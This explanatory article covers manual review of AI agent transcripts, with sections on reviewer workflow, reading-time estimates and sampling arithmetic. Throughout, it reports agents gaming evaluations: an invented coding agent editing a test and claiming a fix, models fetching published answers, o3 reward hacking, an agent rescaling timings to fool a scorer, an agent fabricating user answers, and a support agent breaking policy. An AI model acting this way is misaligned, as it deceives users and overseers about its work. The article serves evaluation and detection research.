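# Manual Review of AI Agent Transcripts and Its Limits

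## What manual transcript review is and how it is done

In manual transcript review, people read the records of AI agents' work to find out what the agents did and why. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, usually by calling tools (such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database) or by talking with a user. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, or one conversation with one user, and a transcript is the record of a run. Companies that build agents, companies that use them to serve customers and government institutes that test them all read transcripts, mostly to learn why an agent succeeded, failed or did something nobody asked for.

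Terminology varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and lists "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for "transcript". Many researchers use the word "log", which usually means the transcript plus data about it, such as times, lengths and scores.

### What a transcript contains

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, describes a common transcript layout. A system message sets out the agent's role and situation, then a user message gives the task. The agent then writes messages with up to three parts each: reasoning, commentary and a tool call. Each tool call returns an output, the agent responds to it, and this repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of budget.

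In an invented example, a software team gives a coding agent a small currency converter that fails one test and asks it to repair the program. The agent runs the tests, and the tool output shows that the program returns 10.01 where the test expects 10.00. The agent opens the source file, writes in its reasoning that the rounding rule is unclear, then opens the test file and changes the expected value to 10.01. It runs the tests again and they all pass. In its last message, the agent tells the team that it has fixed the rounding bug. The automated grader, which only checks whether the tests pass, records a success.

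A transcript of a customer conversation looks different because most of it is ordinary talk. Suppose a shopper tells a retailer's support agent that her kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, a step that she never sees but the transcript includes, and finds that the purchase is 45 days old. The policy in its system message allows refunds for 30 days, so it declines. She writes that she is looking after a sick parent and can't afford another kettle, and asks again. The agent issues the refund, and she gives the agent five stars.

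What an agent writes can differ from what actually happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's reasoning may also be missing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can access it only with some models and setups. Without it, a reviewer of the converter run would see the edit to the test but no stated reason for it.

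### Why a pass rate is not enough

Most published results for agents are pass rates, meaning the share of runs or tasks that a grader marked as successful. The converter run counts as a pass, and so would a run in which the agent had actually repaired the rounding.

Failures are just as mixed. Some are refusals (one model in UK AISI's study of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts declined to engage in at least 30% of its attempts), and some are the fault of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), the model scored 95%. The two scores alone don't separate the grader's effect from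 the scaffold's. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts the underestimate from over-strict numerical grading at 17%, which would leave most of the gap to other causes. It also reports that tool errors account for more than half of all failed tasks on some benchmarks.

Passes deserve the same suspicion. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI (the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST) describe how GPT-5 fetched a published solution to a hacking exercise from the web and submitted the answer. Across the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark, they identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. Four cases are unlikely to change a score much, but the passes on those tasks are evidence that the model can find a published solution rather than solve the exercise itself.

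Agents can also do harm while working on a task. Kirgis and colleagues cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent gets a zero whether it fails because of a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of a project's saved work.

### The argument that reading logs is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues (eleven researchers from Princeton, UK AISI, Transluce, Apollo Research and elsewhere) generalize from cases like these. They argue that anyone who uses a benchmark score to decide on deployment makes several inferences, any of which can be false without changing the score: that the score reflects the agent's capability, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do that work safely. They define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs,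 by people or software, so manual review is one part of it.

In one worked example, reviewers looked for faults in the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once they excluded the faulty tasks.

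The average would have roughly doubled even if the excluded tasks weren't broken, because agents rarely passed them. The two averages imply that agents succeeded five times out of five on those tasks only about 1.6% of the time (50 × 20.8 = 1,040 and 25 × 40.0 = 1,000, which leaves 40 to spread over 25 tasks). The search also began with tasks that almost every agent failed. The case that the tasks are broken therefore depends on the diagnoses. These look fairly solid, because a team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks separately and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 excluded here.

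Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often as Gemini. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, and a language model did the labelling, so the ratio is approximate at best.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the solution to a bad benchmark is a better benchmark. They accept this in theory but reply that, as tasks get longer, no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

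Another objection to transcript review is that a success should count even if the agent reached it by an odd route. Defenders of review answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a small change of environment. Anthropic partly agrees with the objection. Its guide advises against graders that insist on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. The same guide tells teams to read transcripts. These recommendations are consistent as long as people read transcripts to interpret a score and don't mark an agent down for being unusual.

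The last objection is that log analysis at scale needs language models as judges, which is expensive and raises the original problem again for the judges. The reply is that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that a judge reads each transcript only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its context at every step. This objection is the least settled of the three. In the paper's data, one judge flagged almost half of the sound tasks as faulty (the counts are below). The argument about repeated passes also covers only the cost of running a model, not the cost of a person's time.

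### The reviewer's work, in order

Suppose the software team has 400 runs like the converter one and must decide whether the agent may change code unsupervised. A reviewer first chooses which transcripts to read. She can pick them at random or look for runs that are likely to contain problems. Dubois and colleagues suggest, among other things, runs that hit a length limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. If she reads only the failures, she will miss the converter run, because it wasn't recorded as one.

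The reviewer then reads the transcript. She needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions, but the instructions can be hard to reconstruct because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each have supplied part of them. Reviewers can easily make the mistake of skimming the tool outputs, which are long and dull but may hold the only evidence that something went wrong.

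The reviewer now has to notice the relevant action, in this case an edit to a test file. A reviewer who is tired or thinking about refusals can scroll past it.

Reviewers need a codebook to judge cases such as whether an agent's edit was cheating or the test was wrong. A codebook contains written definitions of the behaviours to label, with rules for borderline cases. If a definition is loose, two reviewers will label the same edit differently. Definitions can also change as reviewers find new cases. Dubois and colleagues sorted cybersecurity runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). They later widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. Reviewers also benefit from knowing the intended solution to each task.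 Evaluators at NIST found that their AI-assisted review identified shortcuts more reliably when it had this information, and human reviewers would probably benefit in the same way.

She records the result. The reviewer models in CAISI's transcript tool return a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers, and it is sensible for a person to record the same things. If she records the bad runs but not how many clean ones she read, nobody can calculate a rate afterwards.

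Finally, she summarises her findings for whoever has to decide. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from statistics on the whole set and using single examples only as illustration. Otherwise, readers may assume that one startling transcript is typical of all 400.

### Open-ended reading and labelling

Those steps combine two activities that are worth distinguishing. In open-ended reading, the reviewer tries to work out what is happening in the transcript, with no list of answers prepared. In labelling, she checks whether the transcript contains a specific feature defined in the codebook.

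Open-ended reading normally comes first, because reviewers have to notice a behavior, such as agents editing tests, before they can define it. Kirgis and colleagues describe the move from reading to definition as a funnel, in which reviewers start with a very general question, read examples to find what makes it confusing, and narrow it to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Dubois and colleagues insist that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

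METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had begun using language models to watch for behaviour that could spoil its results, but had no trustworthy labels to check the models against. It therefore built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) from manually reviewed transcripts. The labels cover behaviours such as reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), and the dataset includes confirmed harmless runs for comparison. Definitions like these can also be used outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines "overselling success" to cover an agent that declares an unfinished task done or conceals continuing errors, and uses automated judges to apply its definitions to 8,600 transcripts of real coding work.

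Labelling transcripts produces counts, but it narrows what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer checking only for refusals could read the whole converter run and correctly mark it "no refusal" without noticing anything else in it.

Who reviews the transcripts depends on the activity. Evaluation staff tend to do the open-ended reading; Anthropic says it does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Labelling is easier to delegate. Dubois and colleagues list three groups who can do it: the researchers themselves, domain experts (such as doctors or lawyers, whom evaluators can find through specialist platforms) and general annotators, typically contractors from crowdsourcing sites. One careful person is enough to label a plain fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but they want several people to judge harmfulness or tone, since people will disagree.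 In customer service, the quality teams who already score human staff's calls and chats are the natural candidates.

### Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity

Once reviewers are labelling, it makes sense to ask how often the labels are right. The same question applies to a scanner, which is an automated check of transcripts, either a keyword search or a language model with a definition to apply. The τ-Bench exercise supplies real numbers. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 a failed run from a task, with the policy and the answer key, and had it judge whether the task itself was at fault. These are its answers against their own manual verdicts:

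| | Manual review: faulty | Manual review: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 flagged | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| GPT-5 did not flag | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Prevalence is the true share of cases that have a given feature, such as the share of runs in which a behaviour occurs. Here the cases are tasks, and if the manual verdicts are correct, 25 of the 50 are faulty, a prevalence of 50%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the feature that the reviewer or scanner flags. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, a sensitivity of 92%. Specificity is the share of cases without the feature that the reviewer or scanner does not flag. GPT-5 did not flag 13 of the 25 tasks without faults, a specificity of 52%. Counting GPT-5's flags would therefore put the share of faulty tasks at 70%.

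Whether false alarms or missed cases matter more depends on the purpose of the review. In a search for deleted databases, an example from Kirgis and colleagues, false alarms do little harm because a person can check each one, so the effort should go into missing as few cases as possible. A claim that some behaviour makes agents fail needs more care, because either kind of error can bias it.

All of this treats the manual verdicts as correct, which calls for some caution. The researchers checked the tasks by hand after they had an initial set of automated verdicts, so their judgement was not independent of the software's. Human reviewers also miss faulty tasks and flag sound ones. Measured against the same manual verdicts, the Amazon team caught 20 of the 25 faulty tasks (80% sensitivity) and left 21 of the 25 sound ones alone (84% specificity). Those figures treat every disagreement as Amazon's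 mistake, but the counts can't show which team was right.

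## How long it takes to read agent transcripts

Every manual verdict in a table like the last one costs somebody reading time. A team can estimate the total before it starts:

hours = transcripts × (words per transcript ÷ reading speed + time to judge and record) × reviewers per transcript

The examples below assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute (14,400 an hour), an ordinary pace for an adult reading plain English prose silently. At that speed, a 10,000-word transcript takes 42 minutes to read.

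The UK AI Security Institute's study of cybersecurity agents produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000 words, one person would need about 4,400 hours to read each transcript once, or 111 weeks at 40 hours a week. Choosing and recording labels for five minutes per transcript would add about 530 hours. Having a second person review every transcript would double the total to about 9,900 hours.

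Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that 1,000 tokens make about 750 words of English, so a run of a million tokens is about 750,000 words and takes 52 hours to read once. Transluce, which makes the transcript-analysis tool Docent, says that a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Why transcripts don't read like prose

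Those figures are based on reading speeds for ordinary prose, but much of a transcript is code and tool output, where one character can matter. In the currency-converter run, the whole offence is a change from 10.00 to 10.01 in a test file, which someone reading at 240 words a minute could easily miss. The conversion from tokens to words is also unreliable for transcripts. Code and file paths break into many short tokens, so a million tokens of log probably contain fewer than 750,000 words, but each word takes longer to read.

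Readers also have to go back through the transcript to find where an error began. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and had people find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as two-night totals. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but not the lodging figure. A reader who notices the wrong total in the final plan has to trace it to a price list written much earlier. In the median run, 48 steps (recorded messages or actions) came after the original error, and in 28% of runs more than 100 did.

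Reviewers sometimes need evidence from outside the transcript. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain that when an agent had searched the web, their annotators had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. This work counts toward the time to judge in the formula, so five minutes per transcript may be far too low.

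Repetition makes a transcript faster to read. One model in the UK study produced many transcripts of around 800 messages in which 95% of its own messages were variants of the same refusal. Anyone would see the pattern after ten messages and start skipping. But the remaining 5% could come to a dozen messages or more per transcript, and a reader who skips won't know what was in them.

### What annotators have actually spent

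Researchers who build datasets of labelled transcripts sometimes report their hours, which can be used to check the formula. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. For each run, their three annotators had to name the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 hours in all, an average of 27.5 minutes per run.

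*MAADBench*, a later benchmark paper that compares labelling costs, gives this as 27.5 minutes "per trace per annotator". The "per annotator" looks like a mistake, because the three people divided the runs among themselves. The 27.5 minutes is their combined time per trace, including the later rounds in which they discussed doubtful cases and checked one another's work, so a first reading must have taken less.

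The figure also understates how long reading takes, because the researchers avoided some of the longest runs. For their hand-built agent system, they used only 30 tasks from one of the two test sets and left out the rest because the long logs were too complex to annotate. The runs they kept from that system took a language model about 17,000 tokens to read in one pass, which would take a person about 53 minutes at prose speed. The other runs in the dataset had ten steps at most, which pulls the average down.

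*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) offers a cleaner test because it reports long and short runs separately. Three experts each read all 289 runs. They spent about 31 minutes per run from hand-built systems (33 steps on average) and 14 minutes per run from automatically generated ones (8 steps). With 169 longer runs and 120 shorter ones, the formula gives 346 hours for three readers, which matches the total in the paper.

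This agreement only shows that the multiplication is correct. The reading speed is harder to check because the word counts are missing. But the longer runs came from the same hand-built system that Zhang, Yin and colleagues used, on tasks from the same two test sets. If those runs were also about 17,000 tokens long, the experts worked much faster than the 53-minute estimate, even though they had to write a reason and a better action for every faulty step. In that case, they must have read faster than 240 words a minute or skipped some of the text.

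The two averages also suggest that reading a run takes a fixed eight or nine minutes, plus about 40 seconds per step. This is a guess, since any two points fit a line. But a fixed amount of time is plausible, because readers have to understand the task before they can make sense of the first step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used more detailed labels. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through 148 runs call by call and marked every error with its category, evidence and impact. They averaged 30 minutes on a web-research run and 40 on a software-repair run. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per run, respectively.

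The raw files for these runs averaged 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for software repair. At prose speed, those would take 15 hours and 32 hours to read, so nobody read them in full in 30 or 40 minutes. Much of the gap probably comes from the file format, which includes identifiers, timestamps and settings, and often repeats the conversation so far with every call to the model. A few very long files also raise the web-research average (the longest had 7.5 million tokens). Instead of putting raw token counts into the formula, a team should first remove the duplicates and see how much text a person would have to look at.

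Evidence on the quality of the resulting labels is mixed. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports inconsistent labels in TRAIL, including cases where an annotator's written justification contradicts the marked text. Deshpande and colleagues found that their own checkers changed the labels on only a little over 5% of the recorded calls they reviewed. Both findings may be right, since a checker who starts from somebody else's label can be inclined to accept it. Unlike the Who&When annotators, the TRAIL annotators did not check facts outside the transcript, which the researchers acknowledge would have taken longer.

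Here are the reported times side by side, with the shortest runs first.

| Source | Kind of run | Average length | Minutes per run | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | Automatically generated systems | 8 steps | 14 | 1.8 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Web research | 8 calls | 30 | 3.6 |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Mixed | 22 steps | 27.5 (all annotators together) | 1.2 |
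| In and colleagues | Hand-built system | 33 steps | 31 | 0.9 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Software repair | 33 calls | 40 | 1.2 |

In the two studies that timed both short and long runs, review time grew more slowly than the number of steps. The longer runs had about four times as many steps, but took In and colleagues' experts only about twice as long to review and the TRAIL annotators a third longer. The datasets define a step differently and the annotators answered different questions, so the results aren't suitable for fitting a curve. The pattern could arise because part of the review time is the same for every run, or because readers skim more as the text gets longer.

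Pay may also affect reading time. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators a flat $12.66 per run, which gave them no financial reason to spend more time on a long one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave annotators for LongRCA Bench summaries written by a language model to help them navigate the runs, which average 156 steps.

People still have to read the transcripts if they are to vouch for the labels, even when a model provides summaries or drafts. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs totaling more than 63,000 steps, and calls purely manual annotation "prohibitively expensive". At the rough rates above, a single reader would need nearly 1,000 hours. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels, which saved the reviewers searching and writing, but two people still had to read and review each complete run.

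### Why the load keeps growing

The 6,390 transcripts in the UK study came from nine models, each making ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. Evaluators test several models to compare them, and they repeat attempts because an agent that fails once may succeed the next time. Each of these numbers is modest, but the total is their product, so one more model would add 710 transcripts, or about 490 hours of reading at 10,000 words each.

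Transcripts are getting longer because evaluators now set tasks that take an agent hours or days. Agents can also hand parts of their work to other agents, called sub-agents. When sub-agents run in parallel, an evaluation can produce several times as much text in the same amount of time.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine one such run in detail in *Transect*. Transect is open-source software, developed mainly at UK AISI, that lays out a long run on a timeline with links back to the transcript. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief derived from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce its own finished manuscript. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading all of it at the speed people read prose would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks.

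Sub-agents produced 89% of those tokens. A reviewer who read only the main agent's part would need around 75 hours. They would see the main agent's requests and the results it received, but little of how the sub-agents did the work.

Most of the text wasn't about research ideas. Pilditch and colleagues count 14.5 million tokens of new work in the run (a slightly different measure from the 13 million). Of these, 7.8 million went to reviewing the agent's own manuscript and 2.9 million to writing it. About 2.2 million went to engineering unrelated to the research, much of it sorting out permissions. Thinking up a solution took about 22,000 tokens, which a person could read in 70 minutes.

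That last figure is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know whether the agent had ideas, if the labels are right. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned them and had to give each of the main agent's messages a single principal label, so an idea that came up during debugging could have been labelled as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

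Parallel work also makes the reading harder to organise. The run had 131 separately logged sessions that shared files. The researchers found 922 links in which one session opened a file that another had written earlier, and 102 of them involved a single draft of the manuscript's experiments section. To find out how a false claim got into that draft, a reviewer might have to switch between dozens of sessions, reading a bit of each, and the formula's "words per transcript" doesn't account for this switching.

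### Readers who can follow the transcript

The formula doesn't account for the reader's expertise. Pilditch and colleagues list scarce subject expertise as part of the human attention bottleneck. This shortage deserves separate treatment because paying for more reading hours won't necessarily fix it.

Some tasks in the UK study were at expert level, and the agents had tools for converting compiled programs into a form that specialists can read. A reviewer without that background can see that an agent used such a tool, but not whether it interpreted the output correctly. The same problem would arise in biology. If an agent changes one step of a laboratory protocol, only someone who knows the method can tell whether the change is sensible or ruins the experiment. Language models write fluently, which can make their errors especially hard for a non-specialist to catch.

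Dataset builders already have to choose annotators carefully. In and colleagues recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, interviewed candidates about how they would diagnose a failed run, and checked their work on test cases. The three people who passed had between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another dataset of failed runs, used annotators with at least a year's experience developing and debugging multi-agent systems. This experience is in how agents work, but a cyber or biology evaluation also needs readers who know the subject, and few people have both kinds of expertise.

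Suppose an institute has three people who can judge expert-level cyber transcripts, and each can spare ten hours a week. At 30 hours a week, the 4,400 hours from the first example would take them almost three years. Ten general annotators could help check for refusals and broken tools, but the work that only the three specialists can judge would take just as long. The usual cost estimates are also too low for this work. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that TRAIL cost $38 per run, based on 115 minutes of work at $20 an hour, and few security specialists would work at that rate.

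Experts can save time by reading all the runs of a task together, because they only have to learn the task once. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, each annotator read every run of their assigned tasks, covering 15 combinations of model and agent software per task. Annotators also had the reference solution and could open the environment to check doubtful cases. If learning a task takes nine minutes, having one person read all 15 runs saves about two hours compared with giving each run to a different person.

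*MAADBench* describes a larger time saving in another dataset, where an expert wrote down the expected course of action once for each of 637 prompts and software applied the resulting labels to all 5,169 runs. This suits tasks with one proper course of action, but in open-ended work agents often find valid routes that nobody expected, a problem Anthropic warns about in graders.

### Does anyone need to read it all?

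Evaluators can read some of the transcripts rather than all of them. UK AISI's researchers read a selection of the 6,390 transcripts, then used software to check for what they had found. A random sample of 100 transcripts at 10,000 words each takes 69 hours to read, and may be large enough for studying a common behaviour. Many questions also require only a small part of each transcript. A reviewer can read a page or two to find out whether an agent refused at the start or ran out of budget at the end.

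Sampling mostly solves this problem for large sets of moderate-length transcripts. The 4,400 hours are the time needed to read every transcript, which few teams need to do. Sampling helps much less with very long runs, because it reduces the number of transcripts but not the length of each one. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, long evaluations are also so expensive that evaluators can afford only a few repetitions, so there may be few transcripts to sample from. With a single 13-million-token run, the reviewer has to choose which passages to read.

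To choose passages well, a reviewer needs some idea of where the problem is. In LongRCA Bench, the original mistake was typically dozens of steps away from the end of the transcript, which is a natural place to look. Claims that something never happened are even harder to check. A team can search the logged edits to confirm that an agent never edited a test file, and may not need to read much. But no comparable search can show whether the agent ever misled its user, because a misleading sentence can look like any other.

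This is why evaluators increasingly use software to find the passages worth reading, as METR did when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July 2026. Even then, a reviewer who reads for a full 40-hour week, without stopping to judge or take notes, can get through only 57 transcripts of 10,000 words each. That is about three quarters of a one-million-token run, or 6% of the research run in the Transect example.

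## Which transcripts are read and what the sample misses

A reviewer who reads 57 transcripts a week will leave most of the 400 coding runs unopened, and she will skip text in the ones she opens. If she opens 100 runs and reads a fifth of each, she has read 5% of the text, although "we reviewed 100 of 400 transcripts" sounds like 25%.

Reviewers can miss problems in transcripts they never open and in passages they skip. If they choose transcripts at random, they can calculate a statistical upper limit on how common a problem is in the unopened ones. But within a transcript, they skip what is long or dull, or whatever comes after they think they've understood the run. Sampling formulas can't correct for this because the skipping isn't random.

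### Ways of choosing what to open

Random selection gives every transcript the same chance of being read, so the share of read transcripts that contain a behaviour is a fair estimate of how common it is in the whole set. The drawback is the time a reviewer spends on uneventful runs. If 1% of runs contain the behaviour, she will read about 100 for each case she finds.

The estimate also depends on which tasks are in the set. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large suite of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks. A random sample of the combined runs would give a figure between the two, depending mostly on how many runs METR had made on each suite.

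Stratified selection divides the transcripts into groups and draws at random from each one. Dubois and colleagues suggest grouping by transcript length or by score, so that the sample is certain to include both long runs and failures. If the reviewer draws from each group in proportion to its size, she can still estimate prevalence directly from the sample.

In score-based selection, reviewers read runs with unusual scores. METR did this for o3 on RE-Bench, since successful cheating tends to produce impossibly high scores. From the high-scoring runs, its staff identified three families of tasks where o3 had cheated. They then read every o3 run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left no unusual score. METR doesn't describe reading every run in the other families. If o3 tried to cheat in one of them and failed every time, reviewers would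 have had no reason to look, so the 30% figure may be too low.

High scores don't help reviewers find cheating when the scale has a ceiling. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a run that cheats gets the same 1 as an honest solution, as the converter run did. Dubois and colleagues list other score patterns that make transcripts worth reading, such as repeated attempts at a task getting very different scores, or a model solving harder tasks while failing easier ones. These transcripts are good places to look for a leaked answer or a faulty grader, but a reviewer who reads only them will overestimate how common faults are.

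Error-based selection picks transcripts that contain tool errors or exhausted budgets, which a simple text search can find. It is probably the quickest way to discover that a test environment is broken. However, it fills the sample with agents that were struggling and misses those that did the wrong thing without triggering an error.

Selecting transcripts by user complaints finds only the problems that users notice and mind. In one session described in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a planning agent was supposed to interview the user, but its question tool was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. The agent made up the user's answers and saved them as agreed decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from, so anyone following up complaints would quickly find this case. But the shopper who talked the support agent into a refund for her kettle gave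 the agent five stars, so a review of complaints would miss her session.

Complaint counts also depend on how many people bother to complain. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety evidence, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

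Using two methods together shows roughly how many cases each one misses. METR compared its high-score search with an automated monitor on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the monitor found two more, and the score search found one more. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. The monitor found two of the score search's three cases. If it finds two thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of about six, one more than the five METR knew about. The sample is tiny, and six would be an underestimate if both methods find blatant cheating more easily than subtle cheating, as they probably do. METR says the disagreement between the methods means its counts may be much too low.

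A sensible plan is to use targeted selection to discover behaviours and a separate random sample to measure how often they occur. METR did a small version of this when OpenAI ran a METR classifier over the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten drawn at random from the rest. Ten is very few, and even if all of them had been clean, a rate of 25% among the rest would have been quite possible.

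### Reading only the start and the end

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that reviewers can cover more transcripts quickly. If a reviewer already knows where something interesting happens, they suggest reading about five turns before and after it. This is good advice when those passages can answer the reviewer's question.

Reading only the start and end of a transcript works badly when the end is misleading. In the session with the invented decisions, the 16 empty replies came between an ordinary request for a plan and the agent's closing summary, which was a tidy list of product choices.

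Someone who skips part of a transcript can miss cheating. One agent in METR's MALT dataset had to make a program run faster, and it added a line that divided the clock readings by 1,000 so that the scorer would measure a much shorter time. Dubois and colleagues considered having their refusal scanner stop at the first refusal, but had it analyse whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

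To measure how many problems reviewers miss when they read only the start and end of each transcript, a team can take 30 transcripts with known problems and show just those parts to someone who hasn't seen them. If that person finds half the problems, start-and-end reading has a sensitivity of about 50% for that kind of problem.

### The chance of seeing no case

Suppose a share p of runs contains some behaviour and the reviewer picks transcripts at random. The chance that the first one is clean is 1 − p. The chance that the first two are both clean is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n transcripts it is

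(1 − p)^n

If 1% of transcripts show a behavior and a reviewer reads 50 chosen at random, the chance that she sees no case of it is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

If 1% of transcripts contain a behavior, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so she must read 299 transcripts, which takes about 208 hours at 10,000 words each. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

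Reported rates for real agents illustrate this. The rate for GPT-5 comes from METR's evaluation of the model, as reported in *EvilGenie* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for cheating.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Chance that 50 random transcripts contain none | Transcripts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheating on RE-Bench | 30% | practically zero | 9 |
| GPT-5 cheating on METR's tasks | 2.3% (18 of 789) | 32% | 130 |
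| Severe overselling in real coding sessions | 1.8% | 40% | 165 |
| o3 cheating on HCAST | 0.7% | 70% | 427 |

Reading fifty transcripts is enough to find a common behaviour but unlikely to catch a rare one. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends inspecting at least a few samples by hand, which is enough to learn what the transcripts look like. But five random transcripts would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts 95% of the time.

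### The rule of three

Usually the reviewer doesn't know the prevalence. If she has read 50 transcripts and found no case, she can still put an upper limit on how common the behaviour is. By convention, she rules out any prevalence that would produce no cases in 50 transcripts less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 5.8%.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the equation becomes np = 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. Kaur credits this shortcut, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives an upper limit of 6% for 50 transcripts, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, recommends it for samples larger than 30.

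The 6% is an upper limit, and the true prevalence may well be zero. But if a retailer reads 50 of its 10,000 conversations and finds no instance of the behaviour, several hundred of the 10,000 could still contain it.

The limit is a little lower if the reviewer cares only about a fixed set of runs, because each transcript she reads leaves fewer unread. If exactly four of the 400 coding runs contain an edited test, she needs to read 211 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 299 from the formula. But the software team wants to know how the agent will behave in future, so 299 is the relevant number for its decision.

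All these figures apply only if the reviewer sampled at random from the runs she wants to know about. If she read the 50 shortest transcripts, her clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of problems in the long ones. Similarly, Kaur argues that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless there is some reason to think that the test prompts resemble what users send.

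They also hold only if she notices every case in the transcripts she opens. If she notices only half of them, perhaps because she is tired or reads only the start and end, p in the formula becomes p/2. She would then need 598 transcripts instead of 299, and finding no cases in 50 transcripts would still allow a prevalence of almost 12%. For the same reason, the medical guide tells readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, as well as how many patients took part.

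### Repeated attempts at one task

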